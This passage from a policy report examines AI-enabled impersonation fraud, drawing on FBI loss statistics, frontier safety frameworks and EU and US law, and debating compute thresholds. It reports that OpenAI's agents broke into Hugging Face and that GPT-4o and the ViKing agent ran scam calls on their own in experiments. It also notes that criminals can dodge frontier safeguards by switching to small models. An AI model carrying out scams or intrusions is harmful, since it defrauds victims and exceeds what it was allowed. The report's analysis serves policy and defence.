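| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
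| All types | 22,364 | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses but only 41% of losses overall. This largely explains why the average loss per AI-related complaint was about $39,900, nearly twice the $20,700 average for all complaints. These averages don't show that AI doubles what a criminal can steal from a given victim.

The FBI describes two uses of AI in investment fraud. Criminals generate thousands of different conversations with potential victims, which is a task suited to a language model, and they fake videos and voices of celebrities, chief executives and other trusted people. The second use only partly counts as impersonation fraud, because someone who sees a famous investor in a fake advertisement may well know that the person taking the money is someone else.

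The category closest to the Arup theft is business email compromise, in which criminals hijack or imitate business communications, including phone numbers and virtual meetings, to obtain a transfer. Only 135 of its 24,768 complaints mentioned AI. Losses in those complaints totaled $30.3 million, so one more theft as large as Arup's 2024 loss in Hong Kong would have nearly doubled the year's figure.

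About $76 million of the AI-related losses came from business email compromise, tech support fraud, confidence or romance fraud, and government impersonation. That is 8.5% of all AI-related losses and 1.1% of the $6.9 billion people reported losing to these four types of fraud. Some of this money went to romance scammers with invented identities, so the amount lost to impersonation fraud in the strict sense is probably smaller.

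The report comes closest to a figure for voice cloning in its discussion of "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. The FBI says criminals use voice cloning in these scams and that victims claimed losses of over $5 million. It does not make clear whether this sum covers all distress scams or only those in which the victim mentioned AI.

### Why the count could be too high or too low

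The centre labels a complaint "AI Related" when the information in it refers to artificial intelligence, even if there is no evidence that the criminal used any. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) is typical of news coverage in that its headline calls these complaints "AI-enabled scams", which is a much stronger claim.

The difference may matter most for investment fraud. Winters notes that scammers often attract investors by claiming that AI will trade cryptocurrency for them at a large profit. Victims of such a scheme will naturally mention AI in their complaints, even if the trading system never existed and a person wrote every message. Other victims may blame AI because a caller sounded odd, but the listening experiments showed that people often mistake real voices for artificial ones.

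The count will also miss many crimes that did involve AI, because victims often don't recognise it. Those who suspect AI may not mention it, because they are mainly trying to get their money back. Many other victims never complain to the centre.

The FBI argues that many victims of investment fraud do not realise how far AI was involved, since AI-related complaints account for only $632 million of more than $8 billion in investment losses. This may be true, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because the remaining losses could come from frauds in which victims didn't notice the AI, frauds without AI, or both.

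Two hypothetical corrections show how much these errors could change the figures. Suppose that a third of the AI-related investment losses came from fake AI trading schemes in which the criminals used no AI. Removing those losses would lower the AI share of all losses from 4.3% to 3.3%. Suppose also that only one in five businesses that lost money to AI-assisted email compromise mentioned AI, and that their losses were typical of the group. AI-assisted losses in that category would then be about $151 million, or 5% of the category's total instead of 1%. Nobody has measured either proportion, so the published number isn't a reliable minimum or maximum.

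The breakdown by type of crime is also incomplete. The FBI says each complaint has only one crime type, yet the types listed for AI-related complaints add up to only 13,496 complaints and about $799 million in losses. That leaves 8,868 complaints (40%) and $95 million without a listed type. The main table for all crimes has a smaller gap, of 24% of complaints and 3% of losses. The report doesn't explain these gaps, and the missing complaints could change the figures for a small category like business email compromise.

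Even a perfect count under this definition wouldn't separate voice and face generators from language models, because the centre gives the same label to an email that a chatbot wrote and a call in a cloned voice. The centre could ask victims whether the deception reached them as text, sound or video, much as Ashraf does in his coding scheme for incidents. This would help identify possible uses of voice and face generators, but it would help less with language models, because a caller may be following a script that a model wrote and the victim never sees.

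### Whether rising losses point to AI

The separate count began only in 2025, so it can't show a trend. Winters instead points to total losses. He says these have exploded since generative AI became commercially available, which he dates to the end of 2023, but his own figures don't fit that claim well.

| Year | Losses reported to the FBI | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $3.5 billion | – |
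| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 97% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 81% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 67% |

Losses grew faster in percentage terms before the date he chose than after it. In dollars, though, they rose by more in the last two-year period ($8.4 billion) than in the first ($3.4 billion). The totals also depend on how many people know about the complaint centre. Like the total Ashraf cited, they don't isolate the effect of AI.

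The narrower figure for impersonation scams has the same problem. According to the Consumer Federation of America, people reported to the FTC that they lost $3.5 billion to these scams in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020. But that total includes text messages about unpaid tolls and calls from people who simply claim to be from a bank, scams that criminals ran long before they could clone a voice cheaply.

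Winters also argues that true losses are 7 to 25 times higher than reported ones. His headline estimate of up to $148.2 billion for 2025 is about 7.1 times the FBI total, at the bottom of that range. Multiplying the AI figure by seven as well, which gives about $6.3 billion, would assume that victims who mention AI are as likely to complain as everyone else. It would also multiply any wrongly labelled complaints.

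### The Deepfakes We Missed

Bengio and colleagues also note the lack of systematic data on these harms. In *The Deepfakes We Missed*, Raza (2026) tries to work around this by combining imperfect sources, including FBI reports, a public database of AI incidents, victim surveys and news coverage. Raza concludes that the main harms from deepfakes are intimate images made without consent, scam calls in cloned voices and fraud through emotional manipulation, and that the expected surge in decisive political videos has not happened.

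Raza's main complaint is that researchers built detectors for the wrong threat. In a set of 438 papers on deepfake detection from 2017 to 2025, 389 each addressed a particular kind of threat. Of these, 276 (71%) dealt with faked video of public figures and 111 with audio. Most of the audio papers tested recordings, and none of the 389 had live fakes as its main subject. A bank trying to recognise a cloned voice during a phone call would find little research to draw on. However, Raza's search terms found few papers from security conferences, so the gap may be somewhat smaller.

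The fraud figures are weaker evidence than the count of papers. Raza cites the FBI for losses "in the billions" from fraud with synthetic media, but losses from all complaints that mention AI total $893 million in the FBI's 2025 report. Raza also reports that the number of complaints flagged for synthetic media grew more than tenfold. It is unclear what earlier count this growth is measured from, since the FBI's comparison tables for older victims mark the AI label as not captured in 2023 or 2024.

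Raza argues more convincingly that statistics on business email compromise include some voice-clone fraud that isn't labeled as such. If a clerk pays after a cloned call but describes only the email in her complaint, the complaint is counted among the 24,633 in that category that don't mention AI. This is a reason to treat the figure of 135 as incomplete, but it doesn't show how many cases are missing.

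Raza also considers the objection that voice-clone scams succeed through social engineering and so are not mainly a deepfake problem. Raza replies that these scams did not exist at their current volume before ordinary people could get voice tools. This is almost true by definition, since a voice-clone scam requires a cloned voice. It does not show how many of the same victims would have paid after an ordinary call from a stranger claiming to be a police officer or a lawyer.

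### What a survey can count

Surveys can reach victims who never complain to the authorities. Winters cites an April 2026 survey by AARP, an organisation for older Americans. AARP estimated that 38% of American adults, about 103 million people, had lost money to a scam or had sensitive information used fraudulently. That is roughly 100 times the number of complaints the FBI received in 2025.

The two numbers aren't directly comparable. The survey figure appears to cover people's whole lives, while the FBI's covers one year. The survey figure also combines two different experiences, because a thief can misuse a card number without speaking to its owner. Still, people usually know whether they have lost money, so the survey is reasonable evidence that fraud is far more common than complaints suggest.

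A question about cloned voices would be much harder to answer. A grandmother can reliably tell an interviewer that someone who sounded like her grandson phoned and asked for money, but she usually can't know whether she heard a generator, a mimic or a stranger on a bad line. People who believed a clone would say they hadn't heard one, and some who had heard a real stranger would say they had. Asking about acquaintances as well would raise the figure. If 2% of people had received a cloned-voice call, and each respondent answered for themselves and five acquaintances, about 11% could truthfully say that it had happened to them or someone they knew (1 − 0.98⁶ = 0.114). A newspaper might then misreport this as one person in nine having encountered a voice-cloning scam.

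## Which models the frameworks and laws cover

Three tests determine whether a frontier framework or law covers a voice-cloning fraud. The rules must cover the model (the scope test), the harm must belong to a listed hazard category (the category test), and the harm must be large enough (the severity test). Most voice and face generators fail the scope test, so they need no further analysis. A frontier model that can also generate speech is harder to classify.

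### The policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching one of its capability thresholds, and it has no compute threshold. The capability thresholds fall into three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The €95 million theft from Fideuram was less than a thousandth of that economic threshold.

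Until April 2025, OpenAI also tracked persuasion, which is closer to fraud. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi quotes the category's highest threshold: content persuasive enough "to convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their own interest. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company then stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI's reason was that persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm. thezvi accepts that society also has to respond to persuasive AI but argues that this doesn't relieve OpenAI of responsibility.

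The change probably matters less for impersonation fraud than it seems. The criminals who robbed Arup convinced one employee with familiar faces and voices rather than an unusually good argument. A test of how well a model argues could easily miss the tool that made this theft possible.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* adds that in July OpenAI had dissolved the team responsible for the framework. No new version seems to have appeared by early October, so the April 2025 text still applies.

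The new version seems unlikely to include a category for impersonation, because the events that prompted the rewrite concern attacks on computers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a model called Astra might reach the framework's highest cybersecurity threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) covers more models. Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months on all its publicly deployed models, whatever their size, and on some internal ones. But the policy's thresholds concern only chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and leaves other harms to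 its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. The policy would therefore cover a publicly deployed Claude model that generates speech, but not the risk of its use in impersonation fraud.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, applies to models that "display significant generality", can do a wide range of tasks, and have general capabilities near or above those of other Google models. One of its hazard categories, harmful manipulation, might cover some fraud. A model reaches that category's threshold if it can consistently cause large changes in what people think and do in high-stakes situations while they interact with it, and if severe harm could reasonably follow.

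A voice agent that persuaded large numbers of people to hand over their savings might meet this description. The Arup meeting would not, because the employee watched a recording and never interacted with a model. A language model that only drafted the criminals' script would not have interacted with him either.

Google DeepMind calls the manipulation threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially. The company measures added harm against a world without generative AI, so the existence of other chatbots doesn't by itself keep a model below the threshold. But it may consider rival models when deciding whether to release a model that has reached the threshold. If similar models with few safeguards are already public, it considers the added risk of releasing its own probably low. The availability of free voice cloners and language models could support that conclusion.

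The April 2026 version also introduced lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. So far these cover weapons of mass destruction and misalignment, but not manipulation, so no tracked level applies to a wave of fraud that is large but not catastrophic.

### General-purpose models and systemic risk in EU law

The EU's AI Act places basic duties on providers of general-purpose models and heavier ones on providers of models with "systemic risk". In July 2025 the Commission explained where the boundaries lie in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). As an indication, a model is general-purpose if it meets both of these conditions:

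- its training used more than 10²³ FLOP
- it can generate language (as text or audio), images from text, or video from text.

These conditions are only indicative. A model that meets both is still excluded from the class if it can competently do only a narrow set of tasks, and one that does not meet both can belong to the class if it meets one and is general enough.

A voice cloner meets the condition on output, because speech is language in audio form, but its training usually uses less compute than the threshold. By the estimates given earlier, OmniVoice's speech training used about 1/38 of the threshold compute, and ZONOS3-Mini's main run used at most a quarter. A well-funded company could reach the threshold, since 256 H100 chips would perform 10²³ operations in about 11 days at the efficiency assumed for OmniVoice.

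The requirement of generality is harder to meet, because a model that only turns text into speech looks about as narrow as the transcription models that the Commission excludes. A speech model that also holds conversations, translates and follows varied instructions would be much more likely to count as general-purpose. Its classification would depend on those other abilities, not on how well it copies voices.

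Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. OmniVoice was built on a small language model whose own training may have passed 10²³ FLOP. OmniVoice's speech training used up to 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 3% of 10²³, so it wouldn't make its developers providers of a general-purpose model.

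Even if a voice cloner qualified as a general-purpose model, its provider would have few duties relevant to fraud. Providers of ordinary general-purpose models must document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open models are exempt from some of these duties. None of the duties requires checking that people have agreed to have their voices copied.

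The heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk. EU law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. A provider of such a model must assess and reduce systemic risks. These are risks from the model's most advanced capabilities that could significantly affect the EU market or spread harm at scale to public safety, fundamental rights or society, with no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss.

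The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which providers can sign to show that they comply, lists four systemic risks that signatories must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation.

Harmful manipulation in the Code covers the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, through methods such as deception and personalised targeting, when it is aimed at large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers". A fraudster who deceives a finance director does something similar on a small scale, but the second group suggests ministers and heads of companies more than a payments clerk, and a single theft is hard to describe as a systemic risk. Thousands of automated calls to pensioners would fit the definition better. Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four that the Code names, so a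 provider could add fraud to its own list.

OpenAI interprets harmful manipulation more narrowly in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to comply with the Code and Californian law. The framework covers the same four risks, but its examples of harmful manipulation are influence operations, election interference and campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes. Fraud isn't listed, though it could still be covered because the word "including" introduces the examples.

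OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. It argues that monitoring after release is often better than testing beforehand. This is sensible for fraud, because the same sentence can be harmless or criminal depending on who says it to whom. But without tiers, no test result would oblige the company to add safeguards before releasing a more manipulative model.

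### Theft by false pretense in three American states

California's SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws discussed here that already applies. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The compute total includes later fine-tuning and the training of any foundation model the developer started from. OmniVoice's total is probably several hundred times below the threshold, even with its underlying language model included.

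Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". The dangers listed in the definition include conduct that would be a crime if a human committed it, such as murder, extortion or theft, "including theft by false pretense". Theft by false pretense means obtaining property by lying, so the phrase seems at first to describe impersonation fraud, such as posing as someone's boss to get a bank transfer.

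But the clause covers only a frontier model "engaging in conduct with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". This condition applies to cyberattacks and to every crime on the list. A gang that uses a frontier model to write emails is committing the theft itself, so the clause doesn't apply. It also doesn't apply to a person who speaks through a voice converter, even if a chatbot wrote every word he reads.

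Automated calls are harder to classify. In the ViKing experiment, people chose the pretext and wrote the instructions, and the model then held the conversation by itself. One could argue that the clause applies because nobody supervised the call. A developer could reply that the gang supervised the scheme by choosing the victims, checking the results and collecting the money. The statute doesn't define "meaningful", and it is unclear how a court would read it. The clause most clearly covers a model that starts stealing on its own initiative, unlike any of the thefts described so far.

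To count as catastrophic, a risk must also involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage or lost property, from a single incident. The $1 billion threshold is about 39 times Arup's loss. Losses in all the AI-related complaints that the FBI received in 2025 totaled $893 million, which would fall short even if one fraud had caused them all. At the average loss in those complaints, a single incident would need about 25,000 victims to reach $1 billion. The definition doesn't specify whether thousands of calls by copies of one voice agent count as one incident or many.

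The law also excludes information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, which would cover much ordinary advice on how scams work. A second exclusion covers harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This exclusion might well apply if a language model improved the grammar of a message before a scammer used a separate voice cloner to make the decisive call.

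The California legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that more legislation may then be necessary. But this finding concerns catastrophes, and an ordinary theft would still be too small to count as one.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same wording. The governor signed its final amendments in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats the compute threshold, the false-pretense clause and the human-oversight condition. The law firm Morrison Foerster also says in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* that New York and California define catastrophic risk identically.

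Illinois followed with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the bill's definition "virtually identical" to the other two, and the text from the Illinois General Assembly contains the same clause on theft. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that large developers don't have to publish a framework until 2028.

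The number of models within scope will probably grow. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. More of the models in scope will presumably be able to generate speech, but small voice cloners won't be among them.

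### Five systems put through the tests

The table applies the tests in order. Except where noted, each system is treated as a tool used by a human fraudster. "Not reached" means the system has already failed the scope test for frontier or systemic-risk duties.

| System | Is the model in scope? | Is the harm in a named category? | Is the harm severe enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open voice cloner, such as OmniVoice | No: too little compute and too narrow | Not reached | Not reached |
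| Commercial voice-cloning service | Probably not: too narrow, even if its compute is high | Not reached | Not reached |
| Small open language model | No, though basic EU duties may apply | Not reached | Not reached |
| Frontier model that speaks | Yes | Possibly manipulation; theft only if the model acts without human oversight | No for any known theft; unclear for a mass campaign in the EU |
| Frontier developer's separate video generator | Doubtful, though basic EU duties probably apply | Fraud probably not, political deception possibly | No for any known theft |

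The small language model falls between the EU's two thresholds. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹² = 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP. That is enough to meet the threshold for a general-purpose model, but only about one-sixteenth of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Yet Puri cites evidence that models of this size can already write persuasive text. A criminal who switches from a frontier model to a small one might therefore lose little and avoid the frontier developer's safeguards.

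A commercial service could also combine several models. If a company's voice agent uses a frontier model to generate its words and the company's own speech generator to voice them, the frontier model remains in scope and its developer keeps the duties. The company doesn't become a frontier developer just by connecting to that model.

#### A frontier model that speaks

A frontier model is in scope whether it produces text or sound, but coverage of a voice product depends largely on how the developer built it. Two voice assistants can seem the same to users even if one is a single model that processes and generates speech and the other is a text model joined to a small speech generator. In the joined system, the speech generator is the part that could copy a voice, and it is probably out of scope.

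Developers can also make a separate speaking version of a large model. If they do this by fine-tuning, California's SB 53 adds the original model's compute to the new version's, so the new version would normally stay in scope. If they instead train a smaller model on the larger one's outputs, coverage is less certain, because SB 53 mentions fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to an earlier model, but not this method. Google DeepMind's definition may exclude a small speaking model whose general capabilities are well below those of the company's best, though the company says it may also assess models that are not at the frontier.

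A model's ability to speak changes the category test very little. SB 53 doesn't distinguish between theft by email and theft using a cloned voice, and none of the categories lists voice copying as a dangerous capability. Speech could matter indirectly under Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold if people obey a speaking model more readily than a writing one, but experiments so far haven't settled whether they do.

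The severity test is hardest to meet under the American laws. In the EU, a provider could reasonably conclude that a speaking model that can make millions of convincing calls poses a systemic risk, since the law mentions harm at scale and sets no minimum loss. But the provider would make the initial judgement, and the Code does not require it to treat fraud as a separate risk.

#### A frontier developer's video generator

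A video generator meets the EU's condition on output, since the Commission lists text-to-video generation as qualifying. Large video generators probably also exceed 10²³ FLOP of training compute, and Bengio and colleagues class Sora as general-purpose AI. It is harder to establish whether any exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, because developers seldom publish their training compute. A video generator above that threshold would be presumed to pose systemic risk, even if it could not generate text.

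The American laws are less likely to apply. A video generator would need more than 10²⁶ operations and enough variety in its tasks to count as a foundation model. A developer could argue that making video is one task, while a regulator could point out that the same model can animate a portrait, edit a film and simulate a scene. The developer's other products don't settle the question, because the duty to have a framework applies only to its frontier models.

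The voluntary policies probably leave such a generator out as well. Google DeepMind describes frontier models by their "agentic and reasoning-based general capabilities", roughly how well they plan, act and think, and a video generator can do little of this. It also seems unlikely to reach the *Preparedness Framework*'s thresholds for weapons, cybersecurity or AI research.

If the generator were in scope, a fake political speech would fit the manipulation category better than a fake finance chief would, because OpenAI's examples are about elections and public opinion. Raza, however, considers fraud the bigger problem currently.

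A general-purpose frontier model that generated video itself would easily meet the scope test. Two products that produce equally convincing faces could therefore fall under different rules, because only one of them can also do many other things.

### How frontier developers control voices and faces

Developers mostly deal with copied voices and faces through product safeguards and usage rules, outside their hazard categories. An early example is OpenAI's August 2024 system card for GPT-4o, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. It discusses "unauthorized voice generation", which includes copying a voice from a short clip, and mentions impersonation fraud as a possible harm. In rare cases during testing, the model unintentionally answered in a voice resembling the user's.

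OpenAI responded by allowing only preset voices, which it had made with voice actors. It also added a program that checks the sound as the model speaks and ends the conversation if the voice departs from the chosen preset. In OpenAI's internal tests, this program caught every meaningful departure.

At the time, OpenAI still tracked persuasion as a hazard category, and it rated GPT-4o's persuasive ability as medium for text and low for voice. It treated voice copying as a product safety problem, outside the hazard categories.

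Preset voices stop a criminal from sounding like a particular director but not from posing as a stranger, as GPT-4o did in the bank scam that Fang and colleagues tested. Clark and colleagues found in their 2026 comparison that models such as Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash still use preset voices.

Frontier developers also make tools designed to copy voices. In March 2024 OpenAI described Voice Engine, which needs 15 seconds of audio to copy a voice, and limited it to a small group of partners. The company has since offered custom voices to approved business customers, who must supply a recording of the speaker reading a consent statement. Google Cloud has offered a similar service, also with restricted access and a spoken consent statement. Requiring this statement is similar to the check that Consumer Reports found most effective among the six voice-cloning companies, but stricter because customers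 also need approval.

For video, OpenAI introduced a comparable system with Sora 2 in September 2025. People could record themselves to create a reusable likeness, decide who could put it in videos, and withdraw permission later. OpenAI also added visible watermarks and information about each file's origin. These measures make it harder to use the app to impersonate a colleague, but face-swapping software on a criminal's own computer doesn't require anyone's permission.

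Usage rules cover fraud more directly than any of the hazard categories do. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 prohibit fraud, scams, impersonation, and using someone's likeness or voice without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. Anthropic's Usage Policy also forbids fraud. These rules have no minimum loss, so in principle a company can close an account over a theft of $500.

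They are also much easier for a company to change, and outsiders have little way to check how well it enforces them. SB 53 gives the public a little information. According to AGORA's text of the law, a developer releasing a frontier model must publish the kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The developer must disclose if the model can produce speech, but the law doesn't require it to restrict whose voice the model uses. SB 53's ban on materially false statements covers catastrophic risk and compliance with the developer's framework, so an exaggerated claim about a voice-cloning safeguard would normally fall outside it.

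## Whether wider hazard categories would capture the risk, and which other rules reach it

A hazard category for fraud would at least bring published tests and thresholds, which frontier developers' usage rules lack. People who write about frontier frameworks disagree about what such a category could achieve, partly because they have different harms and tools in mind.

### Four views on widening the frameworks

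One view is that a hazard category covering only frontier models can't capture harm that criminals do with other models. Puri comes closest to this view, arguing that rules based on large amounts of computing miss the dangers of small models. This view is hard to rebut for voices and faces, because free generators far below the frontier can already fake them.

Supporters of a fraud category could reply that it needn't cover every tool to be useful. Ciancaglini and Sancho found criminals selling disguised access to mainstream language models, so some misuse does involve models from companies that the frameworks cover. A category for biological weapons is also useful, even though a terrorist also needs a laboratory. But frameworks cover biological weapons because a model might supply expertise that few people have, whereas a fraudster can probably get most of what they need from a small language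 model or a fluent accomplice.

A more hopeful view is that the category would capture a growing share of the crime, because language models can now hold thousands of conversations at once and some can speak. No one seems to have argued this for impersonation fraud specifically, though the blogger thezvi comes close in objecting to OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework. The view has some experimental support, since GPT-4o carried out whole scams by itself in tests by Fang and colleagues.

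But smaller models improve too, as Puri's figures showed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes two of the reasons. Developers can train a small model on a larger one's outputs, and fine-tuning a model typically takes less than 1% of the computing used to train it originally. Frontier models' share of automated fraud could therefore grow for a while and then shrink.

Criminals can also improve a small model's output by letting it compute for longer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make models below a training-compute threshold as capable as those above it. That would help a fraudster research a company or redraft an email overnight. It would help much less on a live call, where the ViKing agent's two-second pauses were already a problem.

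Other writers think frameworks should concentrate on extreme harms and leave fraud to consumer and criminal law. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* says regulators should focus on the most advanced models because dangers such as help with bioweapons will probably appear there first. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likewise justifies such rules by the "extreme harm" that more capable models could cause. This division is reasonable because a safety team that tests for every crime has less time to test for the worst ones.

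However, ordinary law is mostly enforced after the money has gone. Seven months after the Fideuram theft, according to Reuters, investigators had one suspect, living outside Europe, and hadn't traced all the money. A developer can block a request before the theft happens. This is a good argument for prevention, but a bank, a phone company or a voice-cloning service may be better placed to prevent the fraud than a frontier developer.

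The remaining proposal is to widen the scope of the rules, either by lowering the compute thresholds or by judging models on what they can do. This is part of a longer argument about whether training compute is a sensible measure at all.

### The dispute over training compute

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) calls existing compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker points out that small models often outperform much larger ones. For example, Meta's Llama-3, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon, with 180 billion. Better data and later fine-tuning explain much of this, and a count of training operations captures little of their effect.

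Two of her other objections apply closely to voice fraud. Image and biology models tend to need far less training compute than language models, so a single threshold treats different kinds of model unequally. The same applies to small speech models such as ZONOS3-Mini. She also argues that harm comes from a whole system, while a threshold usually applies to one model. She found no guidance on whether to add up the compute of chained models, such as those in the ViKing agent, or count each model separately.

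Hooker led the research lab at Cohere, an AI developer, when she wrote this. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarizes her case for policymakers. The company has a commercial interest in where governments set thresholds, though that doesn't make the technical points wrong.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) accept that compute is a crude measure of risk. More compute usually lowers a model's prediction error, lower error usually means more ability, and more ability usually means more risk, but each link is imperfect. They defend compute because developers can calculate it with little effort and estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can verify it. They would use it only as a first filter to select models for closer testing, and the test results would determine the safeguards. They think Hooker's paper "lacks nuance" about this limited role.

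*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments can evaluate models well themselves. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), by contrast, calls capabilities a better proxy for risk than compute, and easier to evaluate than risk itself.

The two sides are closer on voice cloning than this suggests. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that some models trained with little compute could be dangerous, which they leave partly to other rules. They also say that risks arising from how people use AI need rules about its use, and that criminal law and liability for damage shouldn't depend on compute. Their defence of thresholds therefore doesn't show that a threshold can deal with cloned voices.

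### Lower thresholds and capability tests

Heim and Koessler propose that anyone who wants a compute threshold for specialised models ask whether risk rises with training compute in that field and whether the threshold would cover a manageable number of developers. For voice cloning, the answer to both is probably no. In the comparison by Clark and colleagues, extra model size seemed to improve clarity more than likeness.

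The number of developers would also be large. To cover ZONOS3-Mini's main training run, a threshold would have to be some 3,700 times lower than the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP. Heim and Koessler assume a price of $1.80 an hour to rent an H100 chip, which they call optimistic. At that price, OmniVoice's speech training would have cost:

8 chips × 9.66 days × 24 hours × $1.80 ≈ $3,300

This excludes the cost of staff, failed attempts and the language model that OmniVoice started from. Still, a rule that covers training runs this cheap would cover many university projects and hobbyists. Puri similarly found that limits on running models would restrict ordinary work.

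Keeping the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP won't bring small models into scope either. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed it by the end of 2028, but the additional models will all be large.

A special threshold for speech would have further problems. The US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological data. Hooker notes that one model exceeded it sixfold without clearly being more dangerous than its predecessors. Developers could also avoid that threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training data. A speech developer could avoid a similar threshold by adding enough text or music.

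Hooker would replace fixed numbers with a moving threshold. Each year, regulators would examine the top 5% to 10% of models on an index of several measures, possibly grouped into general-purpose and specialised models. This would bring some voice generators into scope, but a criminal doesn't need one of the best. If the group were the 138 generators in Müller and Choong's listening game, the top 10% would be 14 models, leaving 124 for a fraudster to choose from. Players in that game recognised clips from the main family of open models as fake only slightly more often than clips from commercial services.

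A capability test would fit the danger better. A regulator could test whether a generator, given a short recording of someone's voice, produces speech that most listeners accept as that person's. The ElevenLabs clones that Barrington and colleagues tested would probably have passed in 2024. A hosted service that failed to prevent unauthorised copies could then have to adopt stricter consent checks. A developer who publishes a model's files can't impose those checks on people who run it on their own computers, so the rule would have little effect there unless it prevented publication. Even then, it wouldn't remove the copies that people have already downloaded.

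### What full compliance by a frontier developer would change

Suppose a frontier developer complies fully with each proposal, while a fraudster uses a downloaded voice generator and possibly a small language model.

| Proposal | What the frontier developer does | What changes for this fraudster |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud category for frontier language models | Tests for fraud, blocks more requests | Nothing, unless the small model is too weak for his script |
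| Fraud category that includes speech | Also restricts whose voice its models can copy | Nothing |
| Lower compute threshold | Little, because its large models are already in scope | Nothing now; fewer new open generators if their developers comply |
| Capability test for all voice generators | Tests its own voice products and checks consent | Nothing now; fewer new open generators if their developers comply |

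The table doesn't make a fraud category useless, because measuring a risk and reducing it are different aims. A developer can measure how well its model runs a scam call even if every fraudster could switch to another model. To reduce losses, it has to stop thefts that criminals can't carry out in another way. A rough formula is:

share of losses prevented = U × D × B

U is the share of losses that come from thefts in which criminals use a covered model. D is the share of those losses that depend on the model because no available substitute would work. B is the share of these model-dependent losses that the safeguards prevent.

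If U were 50%, D 10% and B 80%, the category would prevent 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 4% of losses, even though the developer's tests would be relevant to half of them. These numbers are invented, and no one has measured U, D or B. D is probably higher for automated calls to thousands of people than for a staged meeting, where a person can write the script in an afternoon.

Testing could still be worthwhile as an early warning. If a frontier model becomes much better at keeping victims on the phone, small models may follow within a year or two, and banks would have some time to prepare. Developers would need to publish their fraud test results in enough detail for banks to use.

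### Labelling duties in the EU and China

Some rules apply whatever the size of the model. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets transparency duties for AI systems, and the European Commission names fraud and impersonation among the risks that prompted it. The article has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the law gives providers of generators that were on the market before 2 August until 2 December to start marking their output.

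Three of the article's duties bear on impersonation fraud:

- Providers of systems that talk to people must make sure those people know they are dealing with AI.
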